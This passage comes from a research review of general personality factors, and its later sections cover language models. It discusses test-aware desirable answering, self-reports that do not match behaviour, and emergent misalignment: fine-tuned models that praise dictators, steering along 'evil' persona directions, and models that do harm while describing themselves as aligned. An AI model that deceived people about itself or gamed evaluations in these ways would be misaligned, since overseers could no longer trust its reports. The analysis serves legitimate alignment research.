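| Guileful, manipulative | .09 |
| Condescending | .08 |
| Ethically consistent | −.03 |
| Dependable, responsible | −.15 |
| Warm, compassionate | −.46 |
| Charming | −.72 |
| Social poise, presence | −.80 |

Pettersson concludes that something like a general factor remains when several people watch the same behaviour. The judges rated personality rather than symptoms, so the result is at least as relevant to the general factor of personality as to that of mental disorder. The component runs from fear to social poise and is almost unrelated to honesty or dependability. That fits a social skill better than overall liking, because judges who liked someone should also have rated that person as ethical and not condescending. But honesty is hard to observe in three days, and averaging does not remove an impression that all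 the judges share, which a guest's charm may have created.

In Swedish samples, the general factor predicted later suicidal thoughts, criminal convictions and overdoses beyond what the specific factors predicted. The outcome data did not come from the people who reported the symptoms, so one reporter's bias cannot explain the link. As with job performance, though, prediction does not establish a single cause.

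### What genes can and cannot settle

Family and twin studies suggest that much of the overlap among disorders is genetic. Lahey and colleagues separated the correlations among disorders into genetic and environmental parts. Internalizing and externalizing factors appeared in both, but the general factor appeared mainly in the genetic part.

Studies of DNA have produced less consistent results. Grotzinger and colleagues looked for single-letter differences in DNA, called SNPs, that relate to disorders through a general factor. In an early study of five diagnoses, they found 128. In a later study of 11 diagnoses, which used a stricter test, they found 66 with a bifactor model and only 2 with a higher-order model. They concluded that a single dimension of genetic risk was of little use.

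The later test compares how well a SNP's effects fit if they run through the general factor with how well they fit if they involve the specific factors. Pettersson argues that it goes wrong when a SNP affects both the general factor and the specific factors. He simulated such data, and the test rejected the general factor about 98 per cent of the time. When he used a bifactor model to estimate the SNP's effects on all the factors together, he detected the effect on the general factor in about 93 per cent of samples.

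This is a strong criticism of the test, but a simulation cannot show that real SNPs behave this way, and Pettersson claims only that a genetic basis for the factor is possible. The difference between 66 and 2 also shows how much the answer depends on the model.

Even a clear genetic factor would not have to reflect a single cause, because genes that each raised the risk of only a few disorders could together produce it, as the ten overlapping influences did in the earlier example. Heritability doesn't establish which of the four readings is correct either, since impulsivity or a tendency to describe oneself harshly could be heritable too.

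The general factor might also arise because disorders cause each other, as when depression leads to drinking. If so, it should grow stronger as people get older, but a meta-analysis of 65 longitudinal studies found that its strength stayed the same from childhood to adolescence.

Pettersson tentatively suggests that the general factor of mental disorder may reflect difficulty in adjusting self-control to the situation. This is the opposite of the ego-resiliency that Dunkel and colleagues see in the general factor of personality.

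### Are the two general factors the same?

In *General Factors of Psychopathology, Personality, and Personality Disorder*, Oltmanns, Smith and colleagues (2018) extracted all three factors from the self-reports of 474 people who were or had been in mental health treatment. The factors converged strongly, and the researchers concluded that they probably lie on one continuum. A second study, of 1,630 older adults, used several methods of measurement and replicated the findings for personality and personality disorder.

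Thomas Widiger and two colleagues extended the comparison in 2022 with *The General Factors of Personality Disorder, Psychopathology, and Personality*, which suggests that all three factors reflect the impairments that follow from a person's traits and disorders. Replication Index's *The Evaluative Factor in Self-Ratings of Personality Disorder* (2022) cites the same work in support of the opposite conclusion. Schimmack considers the general factor in self-ratings of normal personality to be halo, so he thinks its high correlation with the general factor of personality disorder suggests that the latter is largely halo too. The correlation is compatible with both conclusions, because each side has applied its view of one factor to the other.

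Negative wording could produce much of the overlap in self-reports. Symptom questionnaires and neuroticism scales both include items on worry, loneliness and loss of control. Someone who readily agrees with unfavourable statements will score high on the p factor and low on the general factor of personality. *The "Big Everything"* offers a hint of this. It tested whether measures of cognitive functioning belonged to a factor that covered symptoms, personality and personality disorder, and only a self-report measure loaded significantly. In the Swedish registers, however, men with lower intelligence test scores at conscription scored somewhat higher on the p factor (standardised coefficients of about −.17 to −.20), so a p factor derived from official records has some relation to test performance.

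The best evidence that the two factors differ comes from twins. Waaktaar, Skaug and Torgersen (2025), in *The etiological relationship between the general factors of psychopathology and personality*, gave 1,538 pairs of Norwegian twins questionnaires about symptoms and personality up to three times between the ages of 12 and 22. The two general factors correlated between −.44 and −.51 when measured at the same time. A change in one hardly predicted a later change in the other, and the largest such effect explained 1 per cent of the variance.

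Measurement error weakens ordinary correlations but should have little effect on the genetic correlation, which Waaktaar and colleagues estimated at −.55 for the stable part of each factor. Only about a quarter of the genetic variance in either factor was shared with the other. All the data were self-reports, so a common response style should have made the factors look more alike than they are. The two factors are therefore hard to see as opposite ends of one continuum, at least in adolescents. However, agreeableness loaded only .25 on the personality factor in this sample, and a factor that gave it more weight might have related differently to conduct problems and delinquency.

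A stronger test would be to compare informants' ratings of personality with diagnoses from medical records, since neither comes from the person concerned. If the two general factors still correlated, negative self-description could not be the reason. They could still correlate because both depend on a shared liability, or because mental illness makes people harder to live with. Informant ratings from before the first diagnosis would help to distinguish these two explanations.

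## What personality questionnaires measure in language models

Researchers have also given personality questionnaires to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. If they count each model as one respondent, they can extract a general factor from the answers of a few dozen models, as they do with people. The factor could again reflect a disposition or a way of answering. With models, unlike people, researchers can start a new conversation for every question so that earlier questions can't influence the answer.

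### Desirable answers in a recognisable test

In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) used this advantage to test models that are now old. They gave each model a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of different sizes, with a new conversation for each batch. The table shows average scores on a 1-to-5 scale for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

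| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One item at a time | 3.31 | 3.25 | 3.00 | 3.64 | 2.87 |
| Twenty items at a time | 4.09 | 4.20 | 3.74 | 4.41 | 2.02 |
| Size of the change, in human standard deviations | 1.40 | 1.42 | .89 | 1.20 | 1.11 |

All five scores moved toward the desirable end, by 1.20 standard deviations on average. Students' scores shift similarly when researchers tell them to fake.

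Scores probably shift more when a model sees several items at once because the items together reveal what kind of test it is. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality questionnaire from five randomly chosen items more than 90 per cent of the time. When Salecha and colleagues told GPT-4 that it was answering a Big Five survey, its scores shifted about as much with one item at a time as with a batch of five.

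A habit of agreeing can't explain the whole shift. When every item was reverse-keyed, such a habit would have pushed four of the five traits toward the undesirable end, but the scores still moved .54 standard deviations toward the desirable end. In this comparison, the shift was 1.22 on the standard questionnaire, which mixes both kinds of item, and 1.15 on a version with no reverse-keyed items. If the effects of desirability and agreement added together, the shift on the mixed version should have fallen between the other two. The negations in the reverse-keyed version probably also changed the answers in some other way.

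As with job applicants, this kind of shift makes traits correlate only if respondents differ in how far they shift. The models did differ, with Llama 2 shifting by .18 standard deviations and GPT-4 by 1.06 between batches of one and batches of ten. A sample of such models could therefore show a general factor on a long questionnaire even if their traits were otherwise unrelated.

### One component across 45 questionnaires

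*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues, 2026) was the first large search for a common factor to present one item at a time. It gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on personality, emotions, thinking styles, values, symptoms and well-being. The main prompt didn't specify whether the model should answer as itself or as a person, but it did say that the item came from a psychometric questionnaire, one of the cues that Salecha and colleagues had found to affect models' answers.

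Plisiecki and colleagues reduced each questionnaire to one score per model, then ran a principal component analysis on the 45 scores. The first component accounted for 47.1 per cent of the variance and the second for 12.0 per cent.

To produce a component this large, the questionnaires would have to correlate at about .46, ignoring sign, if all pairs were equally related. However, the scoring favoured a large component. Instead of using the published scoring keys, Plisiecki and colleagues weighted the items in each questionnaire by their loadings on the first factor in the models' own answers. If one habit of answering affects every questionnaire, this method is likely to capture it in all 45 scores. The 47.1 per cent is also a share of the variance in these summary scores, not in the separate answers, which vary in many other ways.

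To find out what the component was, Plisiecki and colleagues calculated how strongly the answers to each item correlated with it across the models. Three psychology students who did not know the hypothesis rated 300 items on six properties. Two were how far an item concerns inner experience, such as feelings, bodily sensations or an inner voice, and how favourably it portrays someone who agrees with it. The other four were observable behaviour, beliefs about the world, dependence on human circumstances, and how pleasant or unpleasant the content is.

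In a regression that included all six properties and the 289 items with enough data, two properties clearly predicted an item's correlation with the component. Items about inner experience correlated more positively with it (a standardised coefficient of .23, with a 95 per cent interval of .05 to .41), and desirable items correlated more negatively (−.41, with an interval of −.65 to −.16). So models at one end of the component agree more readily than those at the other that they have feelings and sensations, and less readily with flattering statements. Plisiecki and colleagues call this the Pinocchio dimension.

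The component resembles the general factor in people because it separates desirable from undesirable answers. But in people, the desirable end of the factor has nothing to do with denying an inner life. Plisiecki and colleagues suggest that developers may train models both to be agreeable and not to present themselves as human. They add that a deliberate policy is less likely because models from the same developer can score very differently. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 on the component, while GPT-5.4 Pro scored −10.34, the lowest score of all.

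The six properties together explained 22 per cent of the differences between items (not between models) in how they related to the component. Some of the rest is probably noise, since a model given an identical item twice gave the same answer only 70.5 per cent of the time.

Plisiecki and colleagues also asked the models to answer as a typical human would. The models then disagreed much less, and the typical variance between their answers was 61 per cent lower. The items on which disagreement fell most included several about mental images, inner speech and empathy, as the inner-experience reading predicts, but also some about persistence and clothes. A score based on the items where disagreement fell correlated .86 with the component. This correlation is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the researchers calculated the score and the component from the same answers.

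### The forward-reverse test

A simpler possibility is that some models prefer high numbers and others low ones, whatever the item says. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, devised a test for this. They assume that

answer = *m* + *k*(θ − *m*) + *b* + error

Here *m* is the midpoint of the response scale, θ is the respondent's level on the trait, and *k* is 1 for an ordinary (forward-keyed) item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The directional bias, *b*, is positive for a respondent who favours the high end of the scale and negative for one who favours the low end. Averaging over many items of each kind gives

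- forward-keyed mean = θ + *b*
- reverse-keyed mean = 2*m* − θ + *b*

Suppose the scale runs from 1 to 5 and the trait is neuroticism. A respondent with a trait level of 4 and no bias averages 4 on items such as "I worry about things" and 2 on items such as "I keep my cool". A respondent with an average trait level of 3 and a bias of 1 averages 4 on both kinds of item.

The two means share θ with opposite signs and *b* with the same sign. When we work out their covariance across respondents, θ with −θ contributes minus the variance of the trait, and *b* with *b* contributes the variance of the bias. The two terms that combine θ with *b* cancel. Therefore

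covariance of the two means = variance of *b* − variance of θ

Respondents differ mostly in the trait if the correlation between the means is negative, and mostly in bias if it is positive. If trait and bias are unrelated and there are enough items for errors to average out, the variance of each mean is the trait variance plus the bias variance. Bias then accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of that total, where ρ is the correlation between the means.

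Meyer and colleagues applied the test to a 300-item Big Five questionnaire in which 40 to 60 per cent of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed. They compared 56 models with 20,993 people. The table gives the correlations between the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed means.

| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 models | .73 | .64 | .81 | .61 | .68 |
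| 51 models, without those that gave one answer to every item | .63 | .57 | .74 | .55 | .59 |
| People | −.73 | −.74 | −.75 | −.69 | −.82 |

By this calculation, directional bias accounts for 81 to 90 per cent of the differences between models, compared with 9 to 16 per cent of the differences between people. Without the five models that gave the same answer to every item, the range for models is about 78 to 87 per cent.

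Bias can also make a scale look reliable. Across 29 scales and tasks on personality and risk-taking, the fewer reverse-keyed items a measure had, the more consistent the models' answers were across items (r = −.95, compared with −.41 in people). When nearly all the items were forward-keyed, coefficient alpha reached .85 to .96, which researchers would usually take as good evidence of a trait. The consistency disappeared when the keying was balanced.

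This bias is towards one end of the response scale, whichever answer is more flattering. A model that favours high numbers will agree both that it worries and that it keeps its cool, although only the second answer is flattering. A model that gives desirable answers will deny the first and agree with the second, which is scored as low neuroticism. The remaining 10 to 19 per cent therefore includes any tendency to give desirable answers as well as any real disposition. The results don't contradict those of Salecha and colleagues, because a shift towards desirable answers that all models shared would not create differences between them. Some models favour the high end of the scale and others the low end, so the bias isn't simply a learned habit of agreeing with the user.

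These figures may not fully apply to the best-known chatbots, because 46 of the 56 models were open models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), many of them small by current standards. Size made little difference among these open models. The ten proprietary models, all available in spring 2026, were less biased. Their bias was about the same as the typical person's for agreeableness and conscientiousness, but roughly twice as large for openness and extraversion. Their forward-keyed and reverse-keyed means still correlated positively, though more weakly. Meyer and colleagues consider ten models too few for statistical conclusions.

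### Could directional bias produce the first component?

Plisiecki and colleagues did not run a forward-reverse test, and their scoring would not have removed a directional bias. In a balanced questionnaire, scoring with the published key cancels out a preference for high numbers, but weights derived from the answers don't guarantee this. If models differ mainly in their preference for high numbers, their answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items will rise together, and the first factor will tend to measure that preference.

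Some of the items most closely tied to the component suggest such a habit. Those with the strongest positive correlations include statements about overwhelming emotions, but also one about being friends with colleagues. Seven of the ten with the strongest negative correlations come from a single questionnaire on sensitivity to reward and punishment, on subjects ranging from impulsiveness and hurt feelings to clothes and haircuts. This questionnaire usually numbers its answers from 1 ("very true for me") to 4 ("very false for me"). If the study kept that order, models at the high end of the component agreed more with all seven statements, whatever they were about.

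Direction can't be the whole explanation, because then the items' content wouldn't predict their correlations with the component. But a mixture of biased and unbiased models could produce even the relation with desirability. Suppose half of the models answer 3 to everything, and the other half answer 5 to desirable items and 1 to undesirable ones. The first group would agree more with undesirable items and less with desirable ones than the second, so the component would separate the groups, and desirability would predict every item's correlation with it. Yet the first group's answers wouldn't reflect any self-image, because they wouldn't depend on the items' content. The ends of the actual component partly fit this idea, since a small model, Command R7B, scored highest and GPT-5.4 Pro lowest.

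Researchers may also mistake a model's response to what the items say for a bias toward certain numbers. A model trained to disclaim human feelings could reject both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" because each implies a temperament. The forward-reverse test would count this as a bias toward low numbers. This could explain part of the bias on the personality questionnaire, but not why Meyer and colleagues found the same pattern in choices between gambles, which don't mention feelings.

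Plisiecki and colleagues have published their data, so researchers could calculate each model's directional bias from the balanced questionnaires and correlate it with the component. If inner experience were still related to the component after controlling for this bias, the case for their reading would be much stronger.

### Choosing between equally desirable statements

Reverse-keyed items don't remove socially desirable responding, so Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, used forced choice between items of similar desirability. They had two models rate the desirability of 98 Big Five items from 1 to 9, then used the ratings to form 30 pairs. The two items in each pair measure different traits and differ by at most .18 points in desirability. For example, "Am the life of the party" (6.47) was paired with "Enjoy wild flights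 of fantasy" (6.45). In a separate check, the same models' ratings of trait words agreed closely with human ratings (r = .95).

Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answered a personality questionnaire as each of 50 invented characters with known Big Five scores, once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. The instruction to impress significantly raised scores on the desirable traits in all 45 combinations of model and trait when the models rated the 60 statements separately, but in only 4 when they chose between paired statements. The paired format recovered the characters' intended traits somewhat less well, though most correlations with the intended scores stayed above .50. Part of that loss may be due to the paired format collecting half as many answers.

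Some of the large drop from 45 to 4 follows from the design. As with forced choice in people, raising all five traits equally hardly changes the choices, so the format can't show whether a model is high or low on a general factor. The answers to the separate statements can't settle this either. Okada and colleagues gave the characters correlated traits, using the correlations from the 2010 meta-analysis, so any general factor in the answers would come partly from those built-in correlations.

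### Self-reports compared with behaviour

Questionnaires written for humans may also ask about the wrong things. A model doesn't go to parties, but it can be long-winded or refuse harmless requests. Contreras (2026) therefore wrote 300 items about such behaviour for *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* and gave each one 30 times to 25 models from 17 developers.

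The answers formed five factors, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Responsiveness describes a good assistant, one that adapts to the user and gives structured, engaged answers. It was the closest to a general factor, and it drew on 11 of the 12 kinds of behaviour the items covered. But it was not general, because guardedness was almost unrelated to the other four factors.

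To compare the self-reports with behaviour, Contreras collected 2,500 replies to 20 ordinary requests. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the replies on the same five qualities. Three of the 25 models also rated all the replies between them, though none rated replies by models from its own developer. The table shows the correlations across the 25 models.

| | Self-reports with human ratings | Self-reports with model judges | Human ratings with model judges |
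|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 |
| Average | .09 | .13 | .51 |

Human raters and model judges agreed fairly well about how the models behaved, but the models' descriptions of themselves were almost unrelated to those ratings. In humans, self-ratings usually correlate between .40 and .60 with informants' ratings. The mismatch is clearest for guardedness, on which the human ratings were most reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as much less guarded than average, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

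The result for verbosity was better, but self-reports still hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (r = .12). All these figures are imprecise because they come from 25 models, several of them from the same families, but the upper limit of the 95 per cent interval for the average of .09 is only .18.

The five scales were very consistent (alpha of at least .93), but again this was little evidence of their validity. The models also answered multiple-choice questions about how they would act in particular situations. Across the 25 models, these self-reports were unrelated on average to the models' self-ratings on direct statements about the same kinds of behaviour (r = −.07).

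On responsiveness, the self-reports agreed much better with the model judges than with people. This suggests that self-reports and judges share something that human ratings lack. Contreras tested whether one common factor could explain all three correlations. If the self-reports, human ratings and judges have loadings of *a*, *h* and *j* on that factor, their correlations are

- self-reports with human ratings = *a* × *h*
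- self-reports with judges = *a* × *j*
- human ratings with judges = *h* × *j*

Multiplying the last two gives *a* × *h* × *j*². Since *j*² can't exceed 1, the first correlation must be at least as large as this product, provided that no loading is negative. The product is .53 × .59, or .31, but the first correlation was only .18. The difference could be due to chance in a sample of this size, so a single common factor remains possible. A comparison of .53 with .18 was just significant (p = .04), but Contreras did not correct for multiple comparisons.

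The lower reliability of the human ratings explains little of the gap, since correcting for it raises the correlation only from .18 to .26. The length and formatting of the replies also do not explain why self-reports and model judges agree. Models may learn similar ideas of a good assistant from their training and apply them both to themselves and to each other, so they could agree and still be mistaken. Researchers who had checked the self-reports only against model judges would have concluded that models describe their own responsiveness fairly accurately.

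## Whether language models have one good-versus-bad disposition

Language models' descriptions of themselves are a poor guide to how they behave, so a better test is whether models with one fault tend to have others. The most striking evidence that they do comes from fine-tuning, in which researchers train a finished model further on a small set of examples. Training a model to do one thing badly can make it behave badly in areas the examples didn't cover, as we might expect if it had a single disposition running from good to bad.

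### From insecure code to praise of dictators

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code (recounted in Nadaf 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*). Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means at odds with human values. When they presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. The code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect, which seems to depend on what the code implies about whoever wrote it.

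The model gave misaligned answers only some of the time: 20 per cent on eight selected questions, and 6 per cent on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance.

A popular explanation is that fine-tuning changes the character, or persona, that the model displays. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, summarise one version, the persona selection model. A model first learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and later training makes one of them, the helpful assistant, the default. On this account, fine-tuning examples in which the assistant inserts security flaws are evidence that the assistant is malicious, so the model also starts doing other bad things that malicious characters do. Nadaf contrasts this with a more mundane explanation, in which training on one task alters parts of the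 model that also serve other tasks, and the broad misbehaviour is a side effect.

### Persona directions

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. According to Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Runjin Chen and colleagues recorded activations after telling a model to be evil and again after telling it to be kind. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, *v*. If *h* is the model's activations at some point and *v* has a length of 1, researchers can then intervene in two ways:

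- adding the persona: *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength
- removing it: *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v*, which leaves nothing along *v*

Wang and colleagues found something similar in GPT-4o. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) describes it as a "toxic persona" feature that responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening the feature increased misalignment, and weakening it reduced misalignment. Soligo and colleagues compared directions from models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets. Most pairs had a cosine similarity above .8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

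Researchers can change a model's activations along these directions and look at its answers. Personality researchers have no equivalent test, because nobody can raise a person's general factor and watch what happens to the five traits.

Nadaf's July 2026 study did this with a random control for each intervention. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same answers twice, once with a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with a prompt that described the speaker as carefully cautious. Any difference in activations therefore had to come from the description. Nadaf repeated this for medicine, finance, sports and code, and found a subspace of four directions for each. The four subspaces overlapped by .51 on average, compared with less than .001 for random ones.

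Removing the shared persona subspace throughout harmful fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to 0.0 per cent, while removing a random subspace left them at 27.5 per cent. Adding the persona subspace to the original model, before any harmful training, raised misaligned answers to 45.4 per cent at the highest strength within the study's limits, but adding a random vector produced none.

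This is good evidence that the subspace can cause broad misalignment in this model, but it comes from one model of modest size. Removing the subspace also eliminated the narrow bad behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach, so the model may have lost the ability to portray any bad character. When Nadaf instead removed the subspace after fine-tuning, misalignment fell by only about a third, so the fine-tuned model may have had other ways to produce the same behaviour. The subspace also has several dimensions, so it could contain several dispositions rather than one.

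In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (August 2026) changed one feature at a time in four other models. The strongest feature normally responds to attempts to make a chatbot "uncensored" or "evil". Strengthening it in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time, compared with at most 35 per cent after harmful fine-tuning. Weakening the right feature in a misaligned model reduced the rate to about 1 per cent in the best cases. Changing random features had almost no effect.

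However, Vetter and colleagues found 25 features that could cause different kinds of misalignment. On the same prompt, the three strongest in Gemma 2 9B produced a wish for worldwide worship, rigid rules about gender, and calls for mass mobilisation. In two of the models, weakening the feature that was best at causing misalignment did not reliably reverse misalignment after fine-tuning. If all these features acted on a single disposition, weakening the strongest one should have helped.

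### Several ways of being bad

Li and colleagues challenge the idea of a single direction more directly. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions from bad medical advice and bad financial advice had an average similarity of .77, compared with −.04 for those from bad medical advice and insecure code. The model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5 per cent of the time. Removing its own direction lowered this to 1.3 per cent, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3 per cent.

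Part of the difference comes from format. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by about half on average. They also found that a fine-tuned model behaved worse on questions that the original model represented as similar to the training examples. The average rank correlation between a question's distance from those examples and the badness of the answer was −.73. Models that were only told to be evil showed no such consistent pattern, so fine-tuning does not seem to produce the same general evil disposition as that instruction.

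These results conflict with Nadaf's less than they appear to. Nadaf derived the subspace from descriptions of a speaker, before fine-tuning, whereas Li and colleagues derived their directions from fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning on different datasets could activate a single representation of a reckless character to different degrees, while also causing changes specific to each dataset.

In April 2026 Weckauff and colleagues reported a different kind of split. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets and asked each resulting model 350 questions ten times. They also had each model choose whether a description of an aligned AI system or a description of a misaligned one fitted it better.

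| Fine-tuned on | Questions with at least one harmful answer in ten | Choices of the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Financial, medical or sports advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Legal advice | 92% | 0% |
| Security advice | 97% | 0% |

Weckauff and colleagues say the models in the first row have coherent personas and the other three have inverted ones. The model fine-tuned on insecure code was also shown its own answers, each beside an alternative, and asked which it would be more likely to give. It chose its own answer 14 per cent of the time when that answer was harmful and 97 per cent when it was harmless. In a preliminary analysis, the directions for harmful behaviour and for self-assessment were almost at right angles in every model.

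This counts against a single disposition that controls both conduct and self-description. But a thoroughly bad character might well claim to be good. Vetter and colleagues describe legal and security datasets whose makers had filtered out overtly harmful answers. If Weckauff and colleagues used similar data, their models may have learned to imitate someone who does harm while posing as helpful. Such a character's false description of itself would be consistent with its harmful conduct.

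Costa and Vicente proposed in May 2026 that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to tell characters apart, and they call this damage persona-model collapse. They had models answer a moral questionnaire as 100 different characters. GPT-4o gave the highest or lowest rating 19 per cent of the time before fine-tuning and 73 per cent after training on insecure code. Its answers as the same character also became less consistent. In another model, Qwen3, the activations for different characters varied along fewer dimensions after the harmful training.

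A model that has lost finer distinctions between characters might show a stronger general factor only because fewer other differences remain. However, any fine-tuning causes some of this loss. Training GPT-4o on secure code raised the share of its ratings that were extreme to 48 per cent. Across four model families, the consistency of answers fell by 60 per cent after training on secure code and by 75 per cent after training on insecure code.

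### One judge and one scale

Most of these misalignment rates depend on another language model to score each answer. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reproduces the instructions for one such judge, which scores answers from 0 (harmful, dangerous and unethical) to 100 (helpful, safe and ethical). An answer counts as misaligned if it is coherent and scores below 30.

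A single scale can make different faults look like one. Suppose one model lies in 20 per cent of its answers, another insults people in 20 per cent, and a third gives dangerous advice in 20 per cent. All three get the same misalignment rate. A researcher who sees only the rates may conclude that the models share one disposition to the same degree, even though they have no fault in common.

Language models used as judges may also show halo, as human raters do. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) reports that GPT-4's ratings of different qualities of a text correlated at .98 when it gave them in one reply, compared with .32 for human ratings. GPT-4 is an old model, and *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a newer audit of essay scoring, reports an average correlation of .26 after allowing for real differences between essays, with a range of .15 to .49 across judges.

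The halo effect is probably a smaller problem here than in personality ratings, because the judge usually sees one answer at a time and does not know which model wrote it. So the judge's bias can link two behaviours only through something a model's answers share, such as a sarcastic tone. The single scale is a greater concern because it combines different faults even when the judge is unbiased.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, avoided it by measuring eight behaviours separately. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets each, then tested the resulting 104 models on up to 3,202 items outside the subject of the training. Each behaviour had its own scoring instructions, and two judges scored every answer. If *r* is how often a model showed a behaviour before fine-tuning and *r*′ how often it did so afterwards, then

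shift = (*r*′ − *r*)/(1 − *r*)

This is 0 for no change and 1 for the worst possible result. The table shows the average shifts for four of the eight models.

| | Ministral 3 14B | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | .64 | .45 | .58 | .43 |
| Hallucination (false statements of fact) | .73 | .41 | .27 | .00 |
| Discrimination | .70 | .33 | .22 | .01 |
| Abusive content | .64 | .31 | .16 | .05 |
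| Dangerous content | .64 | .28 | .11 | .03 |
| Anti-human sentiment | .46 | .35 | .25 | .07 |
| Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | .44 | .13 | .01 | .01 |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | .18 | .08 | .02 | .00 |

Ministral got worse in every way, but it also scored about seven percentage points lower on ability tests, which may explain part of the change. Gemma 4 became more deceptive but otherwise hardly changed.

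The misalignment rate from Betley's eight questions explained 59.5 per cent of the variance in the eight-behaviour profiles. This could mostly reflect how well the fine-tuning worked, rather than a strong general factor. Suppose that half of the attempts have no effect, and that in the other half each behaviour shifts by .40 on average, with a standard deviation of .15, independently of the others. Across all the attempts, any two behaviours have a covariance of .04 and variances of .051, so they correlate .78, even though they are uncorrelated among the attempts that worked. Domingues and colleagues' sample partly fits this pattern, since one model hardly changed on any of the 13 datasets.

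Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68 per cent differed by more than .20 on at least one behaviour.

### Which of the human tests have been run

Correlating one judge's scores for deception with an unrelated judge's scores for abuse would be the equivalent of comparing traits across human raters. Domingues and colleagues had the data to do this but averaged their two judges' scores, and none of the other studies reports such a correlation. Their two judges agreed more with each other (a kappa of .80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) than either did with a human annotator (about .60), though the human's sample contained more of the difficult cases. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports only moderate agreement between two other judges (.63 on a similar measure).

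Some outcomes are more objective. For deception, hallucination, sycophancy and discrimination, Domingues and colleagues' judges compared each answer with a reference answer or a known fact. Nadaf measured the probability the model assigned to certain misaligned answers relative to aligned ones. This measure requires no judgement of new answers, but a judge had chosen the answers used.

None of these studies has tried an equivalent of neutral wording, which would mean scoring behaviours such as bluntness or caution, where neither a high nor a low score is obviously good. The security-course experiment comes closest, because it keeps the code the same and changes only how the reader should judge its author. Nadaf tried it on the 14-billion-parameter model but could not reproduce the difference in free-form answers. The model gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time after training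 on the insecure code, and 4.5 to 8.0 per cent after training on the version for a course. A small difference in the expected direction did appear in the first step of training.

Another test is whether opposite faults increase together. Sycophantic models flatter people and abusive ones insult them, so a change in manner alone should raise one fault and lower the other. A general shift toward badness should raise both, much as people who call themselves unambitious also tend to call themselves workaholics. Both faults rose in Ministral and Llama, but only abuse rose in Gemma 3 4B. A stricter test would make good traits conflict, for example by asking for an opinion on a friend's terrible poem. If fine-tuning can affect honesty and kindness separately, some models should become more likely to lie to be kind, and others to tell the truth cruelly. None of the studies has tried this.

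The rate of misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions predicted anti-human sentiment well (R² = .79) but deception poorly (R² = .28). Measurement error may partly explain the low figure for deception, because the judges agreed poorly with the human annotator on it (.44 and .36).

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, tested whether persona directions can predict which training data will do more harm. They fine-tuned a model on false but harmless facts using two kinds of dataset. One contained instructions to assert the false fact, and the other described a world in which it was true. The first kind caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, but both scored about the same on all eight persona directions, including the one for evil. The scores reflected that the facts were false but did not predict which kind of dataset would cause more misalignment.

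However, the same study gives some support to the idea of a broad disposition. The more strongly the model still represented the true fact as true after training, the more misaligned it became on unrelated questions. Training a model to contradict what it represents as true is close to training it to lie, and here that seems to have led to other faults.

Intervention is the strongest of these tests. Researchers have run it several times but mostly scored the results on the single alignment scale. The obvious next experiment is to strengthen one persona direction and measure Domingues and colleagues' eight behaviours, each with a separate judge. If all eight changed together in several models, that would be much better evidence of a common disposition than any overall rate.

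### Could a bias in people become a cause in models?

Even if the general factor in people is only an effect of evaluation, it could be a real cause in language models. This is an argument rather than a finding. In the earlier example of halo, being prepared and being sympathetic were unrelated in people but correlated .25 in descriptions of them, because both ratings depended on H, the rater's opinion of the person. If the rater starts to dislike someone, both ratings fall, but the person's behavior doesn't change.

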